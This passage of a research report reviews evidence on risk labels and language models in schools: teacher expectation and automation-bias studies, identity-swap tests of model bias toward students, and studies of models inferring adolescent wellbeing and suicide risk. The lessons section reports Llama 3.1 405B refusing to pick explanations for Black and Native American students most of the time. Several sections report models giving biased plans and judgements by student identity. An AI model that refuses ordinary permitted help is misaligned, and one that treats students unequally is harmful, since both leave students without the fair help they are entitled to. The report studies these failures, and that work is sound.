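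The study also found that teachers were too optimistic on average, and that white teachers were more over-optimistic about white students than about Black students. Since optimism helped students, even a correct flag could do harm by making a teacher's expectations more accurate. Suppose a teacher would have put a student's chances at 80%, but reads a correct score of 60% and believes it, a 25% drop in expectation. If the same elasticity applied to risk scores, which nobody has shown, the student's chance would fall from 60% to about 58%. A few hours of useful tutoring could outweigh that loss, but a student who got the label and no tutoring would be left worse off.

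Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers only good news about pupils, whereas a risk flag is bad news, and the findings on negative expectations are more mixed. Expectation effects may also fade more slowly if a system produces a new score every year.

### The same child with and without a label

Labelling experiments test the effect of bad news more directly. Researchers give every participant the same description of a child but tell only some of them that the child has a diagnosis. Any average difference in how the groups judge the child must then come from the label.

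Across 60 experiments with 8,295 participants, labels such as a learning disorder or a behavioural disorder lowered evaluations by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. Expertise did not appear to protect people from the effect. When participants saw only the label, the drop was 1.26 standard deviations. A list of flagged names gives teachers almost as little information. For the student in the example record, it would show only "high risk", and a teacher would have to open the profile to learn about the house move and the 88% attendance. The effect is probably smaller for teachers who have taught a child for months, because they know far more than the list or the profile shows.

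The wording of the label also matters. Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche (2025), in *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems*, randomly assigned 413 general and special education teachers in Germany to read about a fictitious student with no label, with a "learning disability" or with "special learning needs". The two terms are meant for the same students, and the second officially replaced the first, though schools still use both informally.

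The label "learning disability" lowered some of the teachers' long-term expectations and led more of them to recommend a special school. The label "special learning needs" made teachers more inclined to work on the student's academic performance. Both labels made teachers more likely to believe the diagnosis, but neither changed how competent or likeable they thought the student was. Kashikar and colleagues had expected the labels to cause harm through such stereotypes, but their results did not support this explanation, even where they found harm.

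A generated summary could describe the example student as "disengaged" or as "finding it hard to settle since a move". The German results give some reason to think that teachers would respond differently to the two descriptions, but this is a guess, because the experiment used official diagnoses and a text written by researchers. A diagnosis also has a professional's authority behind it and tends to last, while a flag is a forecast that may change with next month's attendance.

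No published experiment appears to have compared teachers' responses to the same child with and without a machine-generated risk flag, or with two differently worded machine-generated summaries. The closest is a trial listed without results in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register trials in advance. In that trial, teachers see a student's absences, grade average and rank for disruptiveness in class, then mark a piece of the student's work and report what they expect of the student.

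### When staff accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. If staff have this bias, it weakens the safeguard schools usually cite against wrong labels, which is that a person makes the final decision. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) warns that automation bias can cause errors in decisions about students, however accurate the tool is overall.

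*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest recent test with teachers, which concerns marks. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. The given mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for others, where it was 2.

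When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought AI had given it ended up 1.59 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and others were uncertain.

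The direction of this result is worrying because a risk flag is also a harsh judgement. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers suggests that teachers could show the same deference when identifying struggling students, though the experiment did not test this. The stakes for the teachers were low, since the student was fictional and each survey earned a charity 50 cents. But the error was also unusually easy to see, whereas a teacher who reads that a child is "at risk of disengagement" has no checklist to compare the label with.

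A smaller experiment tested the written explanations that language models add to a score. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They judged 20 examples under each condition, sometimes alone and sometimes with advice from GPT-4. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong on four of the 20. The table shows the share of those four that participants also got wrong.

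| What participants saw | Tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 52% | 54% |
| The model's verdict | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlighted words and written reasons | 72% | 84% |

These examples were hard, and people working alone got about half of them wrong. Bad advice lowered their accuracy, and adding written reasons lowered it further, while highlighting had no significant effect. The reasons also took longer to read and did not make participants significantly more accurate overall. People with AI advice were still more accurate overall than people without it, because the model was usually right, but Chen and colleagues found that experienced tutors lost some of this benefit by overruling correct advice. A school that trains its staff to distrust every flag would lose some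 of the benefit in the same way.

Participants were judging tutors' praise, so the study is evidence about generated reasons, not about labels on children. A registered experiment may soon show whether teachers react the same way. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial scheduled for late 2025 in which teachers mark work with no AI advice, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade and a short explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI*, in the same registry, describes a trial that tests whether access to a chatbot changes teachers' marking and their biases. Neither entry has results.

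One common proposal is to withhold the AI's answer until the teacher has formed a view. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* with 59 trainee teachers, who predicted students' final grades from facts such as absences and earlier marks. Half saw the AI's prediction first, and half made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The two groups' errors did not differ significantly, but the trainees who judged first were less confident in their answers. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

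In a study at the University of Turku in Finland, staff behaved much more carefully. For a master's thesis, *Design and Study of Evidence-Linked AI Support for Reviewing Multi-Source Student Synthesis*, Tahir (2026) built a tool that used GPT-5 to judge which ideas a university student had covered in a short essay. Each judgement came with a passage from the essay, and separate software checked that the passage appeared there. All three participants compared the model's claims with the students' writing before relying on them. One said, "we have to check manually things".

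This is encouraging, but three people are too few to show how teachers in general behave, and two of them were also researchers. The set-up also encouraged checking. Participants had already read the first two essays without AI help, and Tahir asked them to think aloud as they worked, which may have made them more careful. Even so, the only practising school teacher, who also trusted the tool most, opened none of the detailed evidence for the one essay she had not already reviewed.

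The Turku tool suggests that checking a claim is practical only if the evidence is next to it. This is easy with an essay, but a tool can accurately quote a staff note that is itself wrong.

### What students make of a flag

A label may also change how students see themselves. The Markup interviewed Wisconsin students who felt stigmatised, but such interviews cannot show how common the feeling is or whether it affects schoolwork.

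Students may sense a risk label without seeing it. Kashikar and colleagues describe earlier research in which students who received pity after a failure concluded that their teacher thought they lacked ability. Unrequested help can lower self-esteem in the same way. A false alarm could therefore harm a student even if it leads only to a kind offer of extra lessons, and hiding the score from students would not entirely prevent this.

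It is unclear whether a label hurts more when it comes from a machine. Feeling judged and being reluctant to share data were among the main themes in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of what teachers and students think about AI in classrooms. One teacher with 15 years' experience thought students might trust an AI's decisions more than a teacher's, because they suspect teachers of having motives, such as keeping troublemakers apart. If so, a student could find a machine's label harder to dismiss. But students in the study recognised that AI makes mistakes and wanted teachers to remain the gatekeepers. The participants were giving views on classroom AI tools in general, not reacting to being told they were at risk.

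### The help a flag can bring

Teachers form opinions about which children have problems even without a flag, and those opinions can also be wrong. *Elementary School Teachers’ and Counselors’ Decisions on Referring Students for Evaluation* summarises research in which teachers saw clinical levels of ADHD symptoms in more students than have the disorder. Their ratings varied with the child's sex and age, the parents' education and how well the teacher got on with the child. A flag based on attendance might draw attention to a quiet student whom a teacher would have overlooked.

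The best evidence that flags can bring useful help comes from a trial at Georgia State University. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied the trial, which randomly assigned 1,037 new students to ordinary advising or to a small team of specially trained advisers. The team used automated alerts, reviewed students' degree plans and contacted students early. After four years, its students had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the other students and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

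Eleven institutions ran the trial, and only Georgia State had significant benefits, so luck or something particular to that university may have contributed. Because the trial tested alerts and extra advising together, the effect of the alerts alone is unknown. Students could not see the risk predictions that advisers saw, so the trial did not test how students would respond to them.

To see what the advisers had added, Schechtman and colleagues then tested whether, among students with similar records, an adviser's choice of action was related to how a student later did. If it was, the adviser may have been using information that the records lacked. Five kinds of action passed the test, and the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of all the advisers' actions plausibly drew on such information. Passing does not prove that an action was well chosen, but the advisers' notes are consistent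 with advisers using such information, as they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that no algorithm had.

Advisers could use the alert to decide whom to talk to, and they learned the reason for the trouble from the conversation. With a generated explanation, staff have a possible reason before anyone has spoken to the student. If they accept it, they may skip the conversation, and the student would then get the label without the part of the programme that seems to have helped.

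## Experiments on bias in language models' judgements about students

An identity-swap test checks whether a language model judges two students differently when their records are the same. A researcher writes one description of a student, changes only the name or a demographic label, and compares the model's answers. If the model gives a more pessimistic forecast for "a low-income student" with 88% attendance than for "an affluent student" with the same attendance, nothing else in the record can explain the difference.

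The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts how researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names got more callbacks. The test suits schools because it can be used without knowing the right answer. Checking Wisconsin's dropout scores for racial bias meant waiting years to see who graduated, and no later event settles whether a child was "disengaged". The test can show that two answers differ, but not which of them, if either, suits the child.

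Changing a racial label in a prompt once and comparing the two scores is weak evidence of bias, because a language model's answers vary anyway. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's essay twice, changing one word of the prompt from "White" to "Black". The essay scored 1 out of 2 with "White" and 0 with "Black". Hardy also found that adding a space or two to a prompt could produce a very different document. To separate the effect of a label from this ordinary variation, a researcher has to repeat the swap many times and compare average scores.

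### 243,000 answers about invented students

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, April 2026) reports a large experiment on sociodemographic bias in six language models. The researchers told the models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience and gave them 900 short descriptions of students. The descriptions covered ten scenarios, such as college advice, an attendance problem and a referral for discipline. Each scenario had nine variants with different information about the student, from almost none to a set of grades and attendance figures, and each variant had ten versions.

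The researchers presented every description under 15 identities. The control was "a student", and the other 14 named a race and sex, an income level or an immigrant background. The models answered three multiple-choice questions about each student with a single letter, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4. With 900 descriptions and six models, that makes 243,000 answers.

The measure of bias is the difference between two averages:

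Δ = average score with the label − average score for "a student"

On most questions a higher score is more favourable. A Δ of −0.59 would result if the label moved 59 of every 100 answers down one step. Every label has the same control, so subtracting one group's Δ from another's gives the gap between the two groups.

The largest differences appeared when the description contained little besides the label, as in "A low-income student is being evaluated for college recommendations."

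| Scenario | Label | Difference from "a student" |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | Low-income | −0.59 |
| Graduation planning | Affluent | +0.39 |
| College advice | Low-income | −0.42 |
| College advice | Affluent | +0.47 |
| College advice | African American girl | +0.37 |
| College advice | Asian girl | +0.36 |
| Selection for gifted programmes | Immigrant family | −0.34 |
| Meeting with parents | Asian girl | +0.51 |

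Family income affected the models' judgements most. In graduation planning, the gap between low-income and affluent students was 0.98 points on a four-point scale, although the models had no other information about either student. Race had a less consistent effect. Asian students did well in almost every task, and African American girls did better than the control in college advice, but Hispanic boys did worse than the control in selection for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities.

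Across all the information levels, 111 of 756 comparisons (14.7%) were statistically significant. The researchers used a correction that should limit chance findings to about 5% of the significant results, or five or six. The 756 comparisons cover only six of the ten scenarios. In the other four (academic support, attendance, behaviour and discipline), a model's answers to the three questions did not agree well enough to average, so Adamczyk and colleagues analysed those questions separately. These four scenarios are the closest to what an early-warning system does, so the 14.7% figure provides little evidence about flags for absence or conduct.

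GPT-5.2 was the least biased model, with no significant overall difference for any of the 14 labels except "working-class". Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between rich and poor students. Even when given a student's grades and attendance, DeepSeek Reasoner rated labelled students 0.29 above the control on average, while the other models' average difference was close to zero. DeepSeek Reasoner favoured every racial group, including white students, so part of that bias favours students with a label over students without one, rather than one race over another. The gap between groups matters more in a school, where every record has a name on it.

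These rankings may change when models are updated. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests of student selection in which both the size and the direction of bias changed from one version of a model to the next. A school that chose a product because it ran on GPT-5.2 would know little about the product's bias once the vendor switched models.

The single-letter answers are another reason for caution. They are easy to score, but Panorama's and PowerSchool's products write prose, and a model may show bias in its wording but not in choosing between A and D, or the reverse. The format can matter as much as the student's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons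 was significant after correction, but asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

Adamczyk and colleagues also stated each student's identity outright, whereas a teacher is more likely to type a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared such cues using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. Stating the user's race, or writing the request in African American English, often produced an average difference between Black and white users, while names produced little or none. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. The study did not cover students, but it suggests that a product could pass a bias test that uses names and fail one that uses explicit labels. A model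 would receive such labels when staff upload a spreadsheet with demographic columns, as Panorama instructs them to on its training page.

### The example record with and without its figures

Bias shrank when the models had more specific information about the student. The average absolute value of Δ was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with grades and attendance figures. For the income labels, it fell from 0.31 when the model had only the label to 0.08 when it also had average grades and attendance. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in the information with associations about the group.

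Suppose a counsellor asks a model about the student in the example record and types only that the student "seems withdrawn". This is close to the study's vague negative descriptions, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged". A second counsellor enters 88% attendance, a grade average that has fallen from 3.1 to 2.4, and two behaviour referrals. These figures fall between the study's "average" and "weak" records. If the study's averages applied to these cases, adding a demographic label would change the model's answer by one step about 19% of the time for the first counsellor and about 7% of the time for the second.

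When a description was vague and negative, the models rated almost every labelled group above the unlabelled student. In selection for gifted programmes, African American boys scored 0.56 higher than the unlabelled student and Asian girls 0.52 higher. The researchers think training against bias may have overcorrected the models. Even for groups that teachers often underestimate, higher ratings can do harm when the first counsellor wants to know whether a withdrawn child needs help. An overly favourable assessment may lead the counsellor to skip a conversation the child needed and so miss the case.

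Including figures did not remove bias from every question. One question asked whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. With vague but positive descriptions, the models attributed the difficulties of immigrant students (−0.25) and working-class students (−0.23) more to lack of effort than those of the control. With average figures, the bias reversed and was no smaller (+0.30 and +0.29). A counsellor would especially want a fair answer to this question for the example student, whose absences could come from a long bus journey or from truancy.

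Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that school systems should ask for detailed, objective information about each student. But every added detail is also private data about a child that the school passes to a software company. For school performance, this conflict is fairly mild. The details that reduced bias were a grade average, an attendance rate, a count of disciplinary incidents and a list of activities, and staff can enter them without the student's name, race or family income.

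The conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy is much sharper for wellbeing. To replace "seems withdrawn" with specific details, a counsellor would have to enter survey answers, notes of conversations or what the child said about home. The experiment did not test whether such details reduce bias. A school that supplied them would share some of its most sensitive records for a benefit that researchers have shown only for grades and attendance.

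### Behaviour plans under different names

The best-known identity-swap test of products made for schools examined behaviour intervention plans, which set out how staff should respond to a student's conduct. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, published the test in August as part of an assessment of four AI assistants for teachers: Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It found racial differences in the plans from Gemini and MagicSchool.

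According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, testers ran the same prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female. For "Annie", Gemini emphasised "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement of desired behaviour. For "Kareem", it gave one line about defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, and did not mention positive reinforcement.

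A teacher who saw only Lakeesha's plan would have no reason to object to it, because responding immediately to aggression is ordinary advice. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said he had read individual plans for the Black-coded names and thought they were "pretty good" (Prothero, 2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*). He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole set with the plans for white-coded names.

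Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the plans for white-coded names recommend positive reinforcement, compared with 60% of those for Black-coded names. A human reviewer reading one plan at a time could catch a bad plan but would not detect this gap, because a plan without positive reinforcement would be unremarkable in either group.

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. With 50 plans in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points about 3% of the time. Such a chance gap is unlikely for any one feature, but a reader who compares 100 plans on tone, length, praise and punishment will probably find some difference. Chalkbeat describes the plans for Black-coded names as more punitive, but the examples it quotes differ mainly in emphasis and detail, and it does not report how often each kind of advice appeared.

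Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the findings. But Google switched off the Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while the company did more testing. MagicSchool's website promoted its assistant as an "unbiased tool" for decisions about restorative practices. The company said its product includes a warning about bias and an instruction not to enter students' names. If teachers follow that instruction, it would remove the cue that Common Sense Media tested.

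Common Sense Media advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans at all. Besides citing the race test, its *AI Teacher Assistants* argues that these plans, like special-education plans and progress reports, require someone to combine information from many sources over a long time, and that the tools write them from very little information. If Adamczyk's results carry over to behaviour plans, bias is also likely to be largest when the prompt is short and includes a name.

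### Which names models give to struggling students

In another experiment, the models chose the names themselves. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five models available in 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. Some prompts asked for a story about an American star student who mentors a struggling student in a particular subject. The prompts didn't mention race or sex. The researchers then counted the names the models gave to each role.

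| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

In about 18% of the 75,000 stories, the struggling student was called Maria. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish, her first language. Vassel told Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024) that the team had expected bias but its size shocked them. The largest ratios in the study, some of them above 1,000 to 1, arise partly because the models hardly ever gave certain names to the star student. The counts are a better guide, and they are also lopsided. Amari, a name common among Black Americans, is an exception that came entirely from Google's PaLM 2.

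These stories show which names the models associated with needing help, but not that a model would misjudge a real student named Maria whose grades it could see. The later models Adamczyk tested also had such associations, at least about income, but figures mostly outweighed them. The models in the stories study are also three years old. Still, the finding gives schools a reason to leave names out when they ask a model which students are struggling.

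### Lessons, feedback and tutoring

A label can also affect what a model gives a student to read. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with 27 characteristics, such as "low-income", "neurodivergent" and "female". In one task, a model chose among ready-made explanations of a topic at three to five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the school grade needed to read it.

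Differences were largest for income and disability, and smallest for sex and race. The researchers standardised the scores within each set of labels, so the results show which labels stood out but not by how many grade levels. Some differences were also visible in the text itself. For example, GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student in terms of trading apples for oranges, and to a high-income student in terms of international business.

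The direction of the bias depended on the task. GPT-4o gave students with disabilities harder texts than other students when it chose among news articles, but easier ones when it wrote explanations itself. Either bias could hold a student back. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation for Black and Native American students more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 20% for every other group. The refusals may have come from training meant to prevent discrimination, but a refusal does little to help the student.

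Labels about a student's attitude also had an effect. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on the same 600 essays by eighth-graders while changing one sentence about the writer. When that sentence described the student as "unmotivated", the share of words like "let's", "great" and "love" in the comments rose from 5.8% to about 10%. Students described as motivated got more direct criticism of their writing. Encouraging an unmotivated student may be good teaching, but if a risk flag wrongly labels a student as unmotivated, the student loses criticism that would have improved the essay. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

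*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, September 2026) found no tendency among five AI tutors for better models to be fairer. Each tutor taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to a simulated student, played by another language model. Between conversations, the researchers changed only what they told the tutor about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. A third model, which the researchers had checked against human markers, judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, gave the student something to do next and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

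For each question, the researchers compared the conversations for two groups. They ranked the differences by size and added up the ranks in favour of each group, *W*₁ and *W*₂:

r = (W₁ − W₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

The value of *r* is 0 if neither group did better and 1 or −1 if one group did better every time. The researchers treated a difference of at least 0.10 in either direction as one that matters in practice. The weakest tutor, Llama-3.1-8B, reached this threshold in only one of 12 combinations of subject and demographic trait, while Qwen2.5-7B reached it in seven. The largest gap, 0.28 for first language in physics, came from the much bigger DeepSeek-R1-70B. Extra training in how to teach made Qwen's tone more even across groups in physics and chemistry but widened its gaps by first language in all three subjects.

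Zhao and colleagues averaged the size of *r* over several measures and ignored its direction, so these figures do not show which students got better tutoring. Chance also keeps such averages above zero, even for an unbiased tutor. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions, few enough for chance alone to produce an average of about 0.08. Its physics average of 0.21 for first language is well above that, but a result just over 0.10 is weak evidence of bias.

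Llama's good result also depended on how the tutor learned about the student. When the researchers gave it only a name, its gap in physics rose to 0.21 for names that differed in both gender and ethnicity, larger than any gap for GPT-5-mini in the same test. The study tested only five tutors, so stronger models may still usually be fairer, and in Adamczyk's experiment GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-nano. But a school cannot assume that a more capable model treats students alike.

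### Compared with teachers

Some of these biases closely resemble teachers' biases. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research in which teachers expected less of poorer students than of richer students with the same results, were less likely to recommend them for demanding courses, and expected more of Asian students in mathematics. The models' judgements showed much the same biases. Tan and colleagues describe studies in which teachers, especially white teachers, gave minority students more praise and less useful criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. The models' comments on essays followed the same pattern.

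Teachers have tended to underestimate Black students' prospects, but the models Adamczyk tested rated African American girls above the control when giving college advice. A counsellor who corrects for human prejudice could therefore adjust a model's answer in the wrong direction.

None of these experiments gave teachers the same descriptions, so the results cannot show whether a model is more or less biased than the person it would assist. The experiments also used invented or simulated students, mostly in American settings, and none followed a real child to see whether a biased answer affected them. The adult using the model might ignore a biased answer, although the Greek marking experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

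A model's bias can affect students in every school that uses the product, whereas a counsellor's prejudice affects only that counsellor's students. But scale can also make it easier to find and stop bias. Researchers can test a set of models with 243,000 questions, which they could never do with a school's staff, and Google could withdraw its behaviour-plan shortcut from all its users at once.

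## Can a language model infer a young person's wellbeing from text?

Even a model that treats every group of students alike can be wrong about how a student feels, because it has only a record of what the student wrote or did.

In psychology, construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A count of messages sent after midnight is a good measure of late-night messaging but a poor measure of insomnia, because one teenager may be happily awake at 1 a.m. while another lies sleepless with the phone off. When a language model judges wellbeing, construct validity depends on whether the text supports the model's conclusion about a person's inner state. A kind message from a friend shows that the friend offered support, but not whether the student felt supported.

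### Eighty adolescents and their messages

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can infer adolescents' wellbeing from their messages. Eighty adolescents donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires about the past month. Ten models then predicted their questionnaire answers from the messages of the same 30 days. The study judged these predictions against the adolescents' own answers.

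The researchers recruited the 80 participants through paediatric practices that screen patients for depression, not through schools, and describe them as having a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The results may therefore not carry over to an ordinary class. All ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the researchers could keep the messages on secure computers. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models.

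The best of four methods searched each adolescent's messages for language teenagers might use to describe an experience in a chat, rather than for the questionnaire's formal wording. It gave these results.

| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness to the adolescents' scores | Correlation with the adolescents' scores | Spread of predictions, as a share of the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative peer experiences, such as exclusion and rumours | 92% | 0.27 | 110% |
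| Discrimination | 87% | 0.31 | 95% |
| Talk about mental health | 82% | 0.38 | 92% |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | −0.14 | 45% |
| Belonging | 76% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Problematic internet use | 74% | −0.23 | 55% |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 74% | 0.05 | 74% |
| Social support | 69% | −0.22 | 58% |

The models had some success with the first three measures, which concern events that can happen in the messages themselves, such as a friend blocking someone, a classmate sending a slur, or the adolescent mentioning self-harm. The predictions did not help identify who had scored high or low on the other five measures, which depend more on how adolescents felt about their lives.

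Even the successful models were modestly accurate. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation between adolescents, and one of 0.27 for about 7%. These models used a month of private conversations, far more than most schools hold on any student.

The division between visible events and feelings is also less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest. Ding and colleagues describe the support questionnaire as measuring supportive interactions that adolescents received, which seem likely to show up in messages. The models predicted discrimination better, though it was also a matter of what the adolescents perceived. The results fit the researchers' explanation, but eight questionnaires are too few to establish a general rule about which states a model can infer.

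### How a close score can be useless

The closeness figures look much better than the correlations because they measure something different. For each adolescent, closeness is

1 − |predicted score − reported score| / range of possible scores

Suppose three students score 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model predicts 3.2, 3 and 2.8. The average error is 0.8 points, a fifth of the four-point range, so closeness is 80%. But the model has ranked the students in reverse order, so a counsellor who used its scores to decide whom to see first would start with the wrong student.

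The results were similar for social comparison, the tendency to measure oneself against others. Closeness was 83%, but the correlation between the predictions and the adolescents' own scores was −0.14. The predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores because the models gave most adolescents similar scores near the middle of the range. Scoring this way can produce fairly high closeness without any knowledge of the individuals.

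With only 78 adolescents, a correlation of −0.14 is compatible with no relationship, so it does not show a reliable inverse relationship. The correlation for support was somewhat more negative, at −0.22. A plausible explanation is that adolescents who get many comforting messages are the ones who most need comfort.

### From a kind message to a feeling of support

To see where the predictions went wrong, Ding and colleagues analysed 204 reasoning traces, half from predictions with smaller errors and half from predictions with larger ones. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. The researchers classified each sentence by its function, such as quoting a message, interpreting it or settling on a score. A trace shows which messages the model cited and how it explained them, though it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

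In one trace, a model identified that friends had listened and offered practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the adolescent had reported 0. In another, a model discounted several supportive exchanges as casual or as support the adolescent had given, and predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. A third model treated affectionate emojis and frequent chats as proof of belonging and gave the maximum score of 7 to an adolescent who had reported 2.

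Models also treated a lack of information as evidence that there was no problem. One found no signs that social media made an adolescent anxious or kept them from other activities, so it gave a score of 0, but the adolescent had reported 3.33. In a school, the same mistake could lead a model to rate a student as fine because nobody had recorded a problem.

Even when an event was visible in the text, a model could mistake who was involved. One model combined an adolescent's replies to friends' disclosures with other mentions of suicidal thoughts, and predicted frequent conversations about mental health for someone who had reported having none. In more accurate reasoning traces, the model checked whether an insult was aimed at the adolescent or at someone else.

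A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about who said what to whom. Ding and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model can supply a feeling that the messages do not contain. They are right that a model cannot establish how one person feels from such messages, but prediction does not require this. For example, a sixth-grader's attendance helps predict whether the student will earn a diploma. Messages could in principle predict loneliness in the same way, although they did not in this study.

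### Agreement with clinicians on suicide risk

Some studies report much better results for suicide risk, and the reference standard explains much of the difference. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had three models rate how appropriate 48 replies to a suicidal person were, using expert suicidologists' ratings as the reference standard. The correlations were 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.93 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.81 for Gemini 1.5, though all three models rated most of the replies more favourably than the experts did. The models were judging replies in hypothetical scenarios, so the result does not show that they can tell which student is at risk.

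McBain's team also put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. The reference standard was experts' ratings of how risky each question was to answer. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such studies, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and no chatbot directly answered the very-high-risk ones. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reported that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in the middle. This study, too, tested how chatbots handle questions rather than how they assess people.

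*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a school's problem because it uses transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for young people. All 100 users were female and at least 14 years old. Four trained counsellors from the service scored each transcript on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The researchers chose 25 cases from each of four risk levels and had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, score the same transcripts.

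With worked examples in its instructions, the model correctly identified 42% of moderate-risk cases, 48% of high-risk cases and 31% of very-high-risk cases. Without the examples, it identified only 6% of very-high-risk cases. In one transcript, its output mentioned the user's plan for suicide but then stated that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

Mixtral's accuracy varied widely between risk factors. Thomas and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of cases and non-cases that the model identified correctly, so guessing scores 50%. Mixtral scored 97% for hearing voices but only 62% for social withdrawal. The counsellors who read the same transcripts agreed closely about who was withdrawn, so the evidence was in the text and the model failed to interpret it. Mixtral is old by current standards, and better models can fix that kind of failure.

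More recent models seem to read clinical conversations well. A study of ten models and 108 clinicians, described in idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), found that models identified psychiatric symptoms in interview transcripts about as accurately as the clinicians, most of whom were young. The researchers still want studies with real patients before any clinical use. A psychiatric interview is also a more favourable test than a student's history essay, because the interviewer has asked about the symptoms.

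Clinicians' opinions are also an imperfect reference standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts who rated AI safety disagreed because of their different professional philosophies rather than measurement error. An average of their ratings may not match any expert's view. The counsellors in Thomas's study agreed well about low-risk cases but noticeably less about high-risk ones, and the study did not track what later happened to the young people.

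### Listening for risk in speech

The SpeechWellness Challenge invited research teams to detect suicide risk from recordings of Chinese adolescents, whose average age was about 14. In the recordings, participants said how they managed extreme distress, read a fable aloud and described a picture of a facial expression. Half of the participants had been diagnosed as at risk of suicide, and the challenge used these diagnoses as the standard for judging the teams' predictions.

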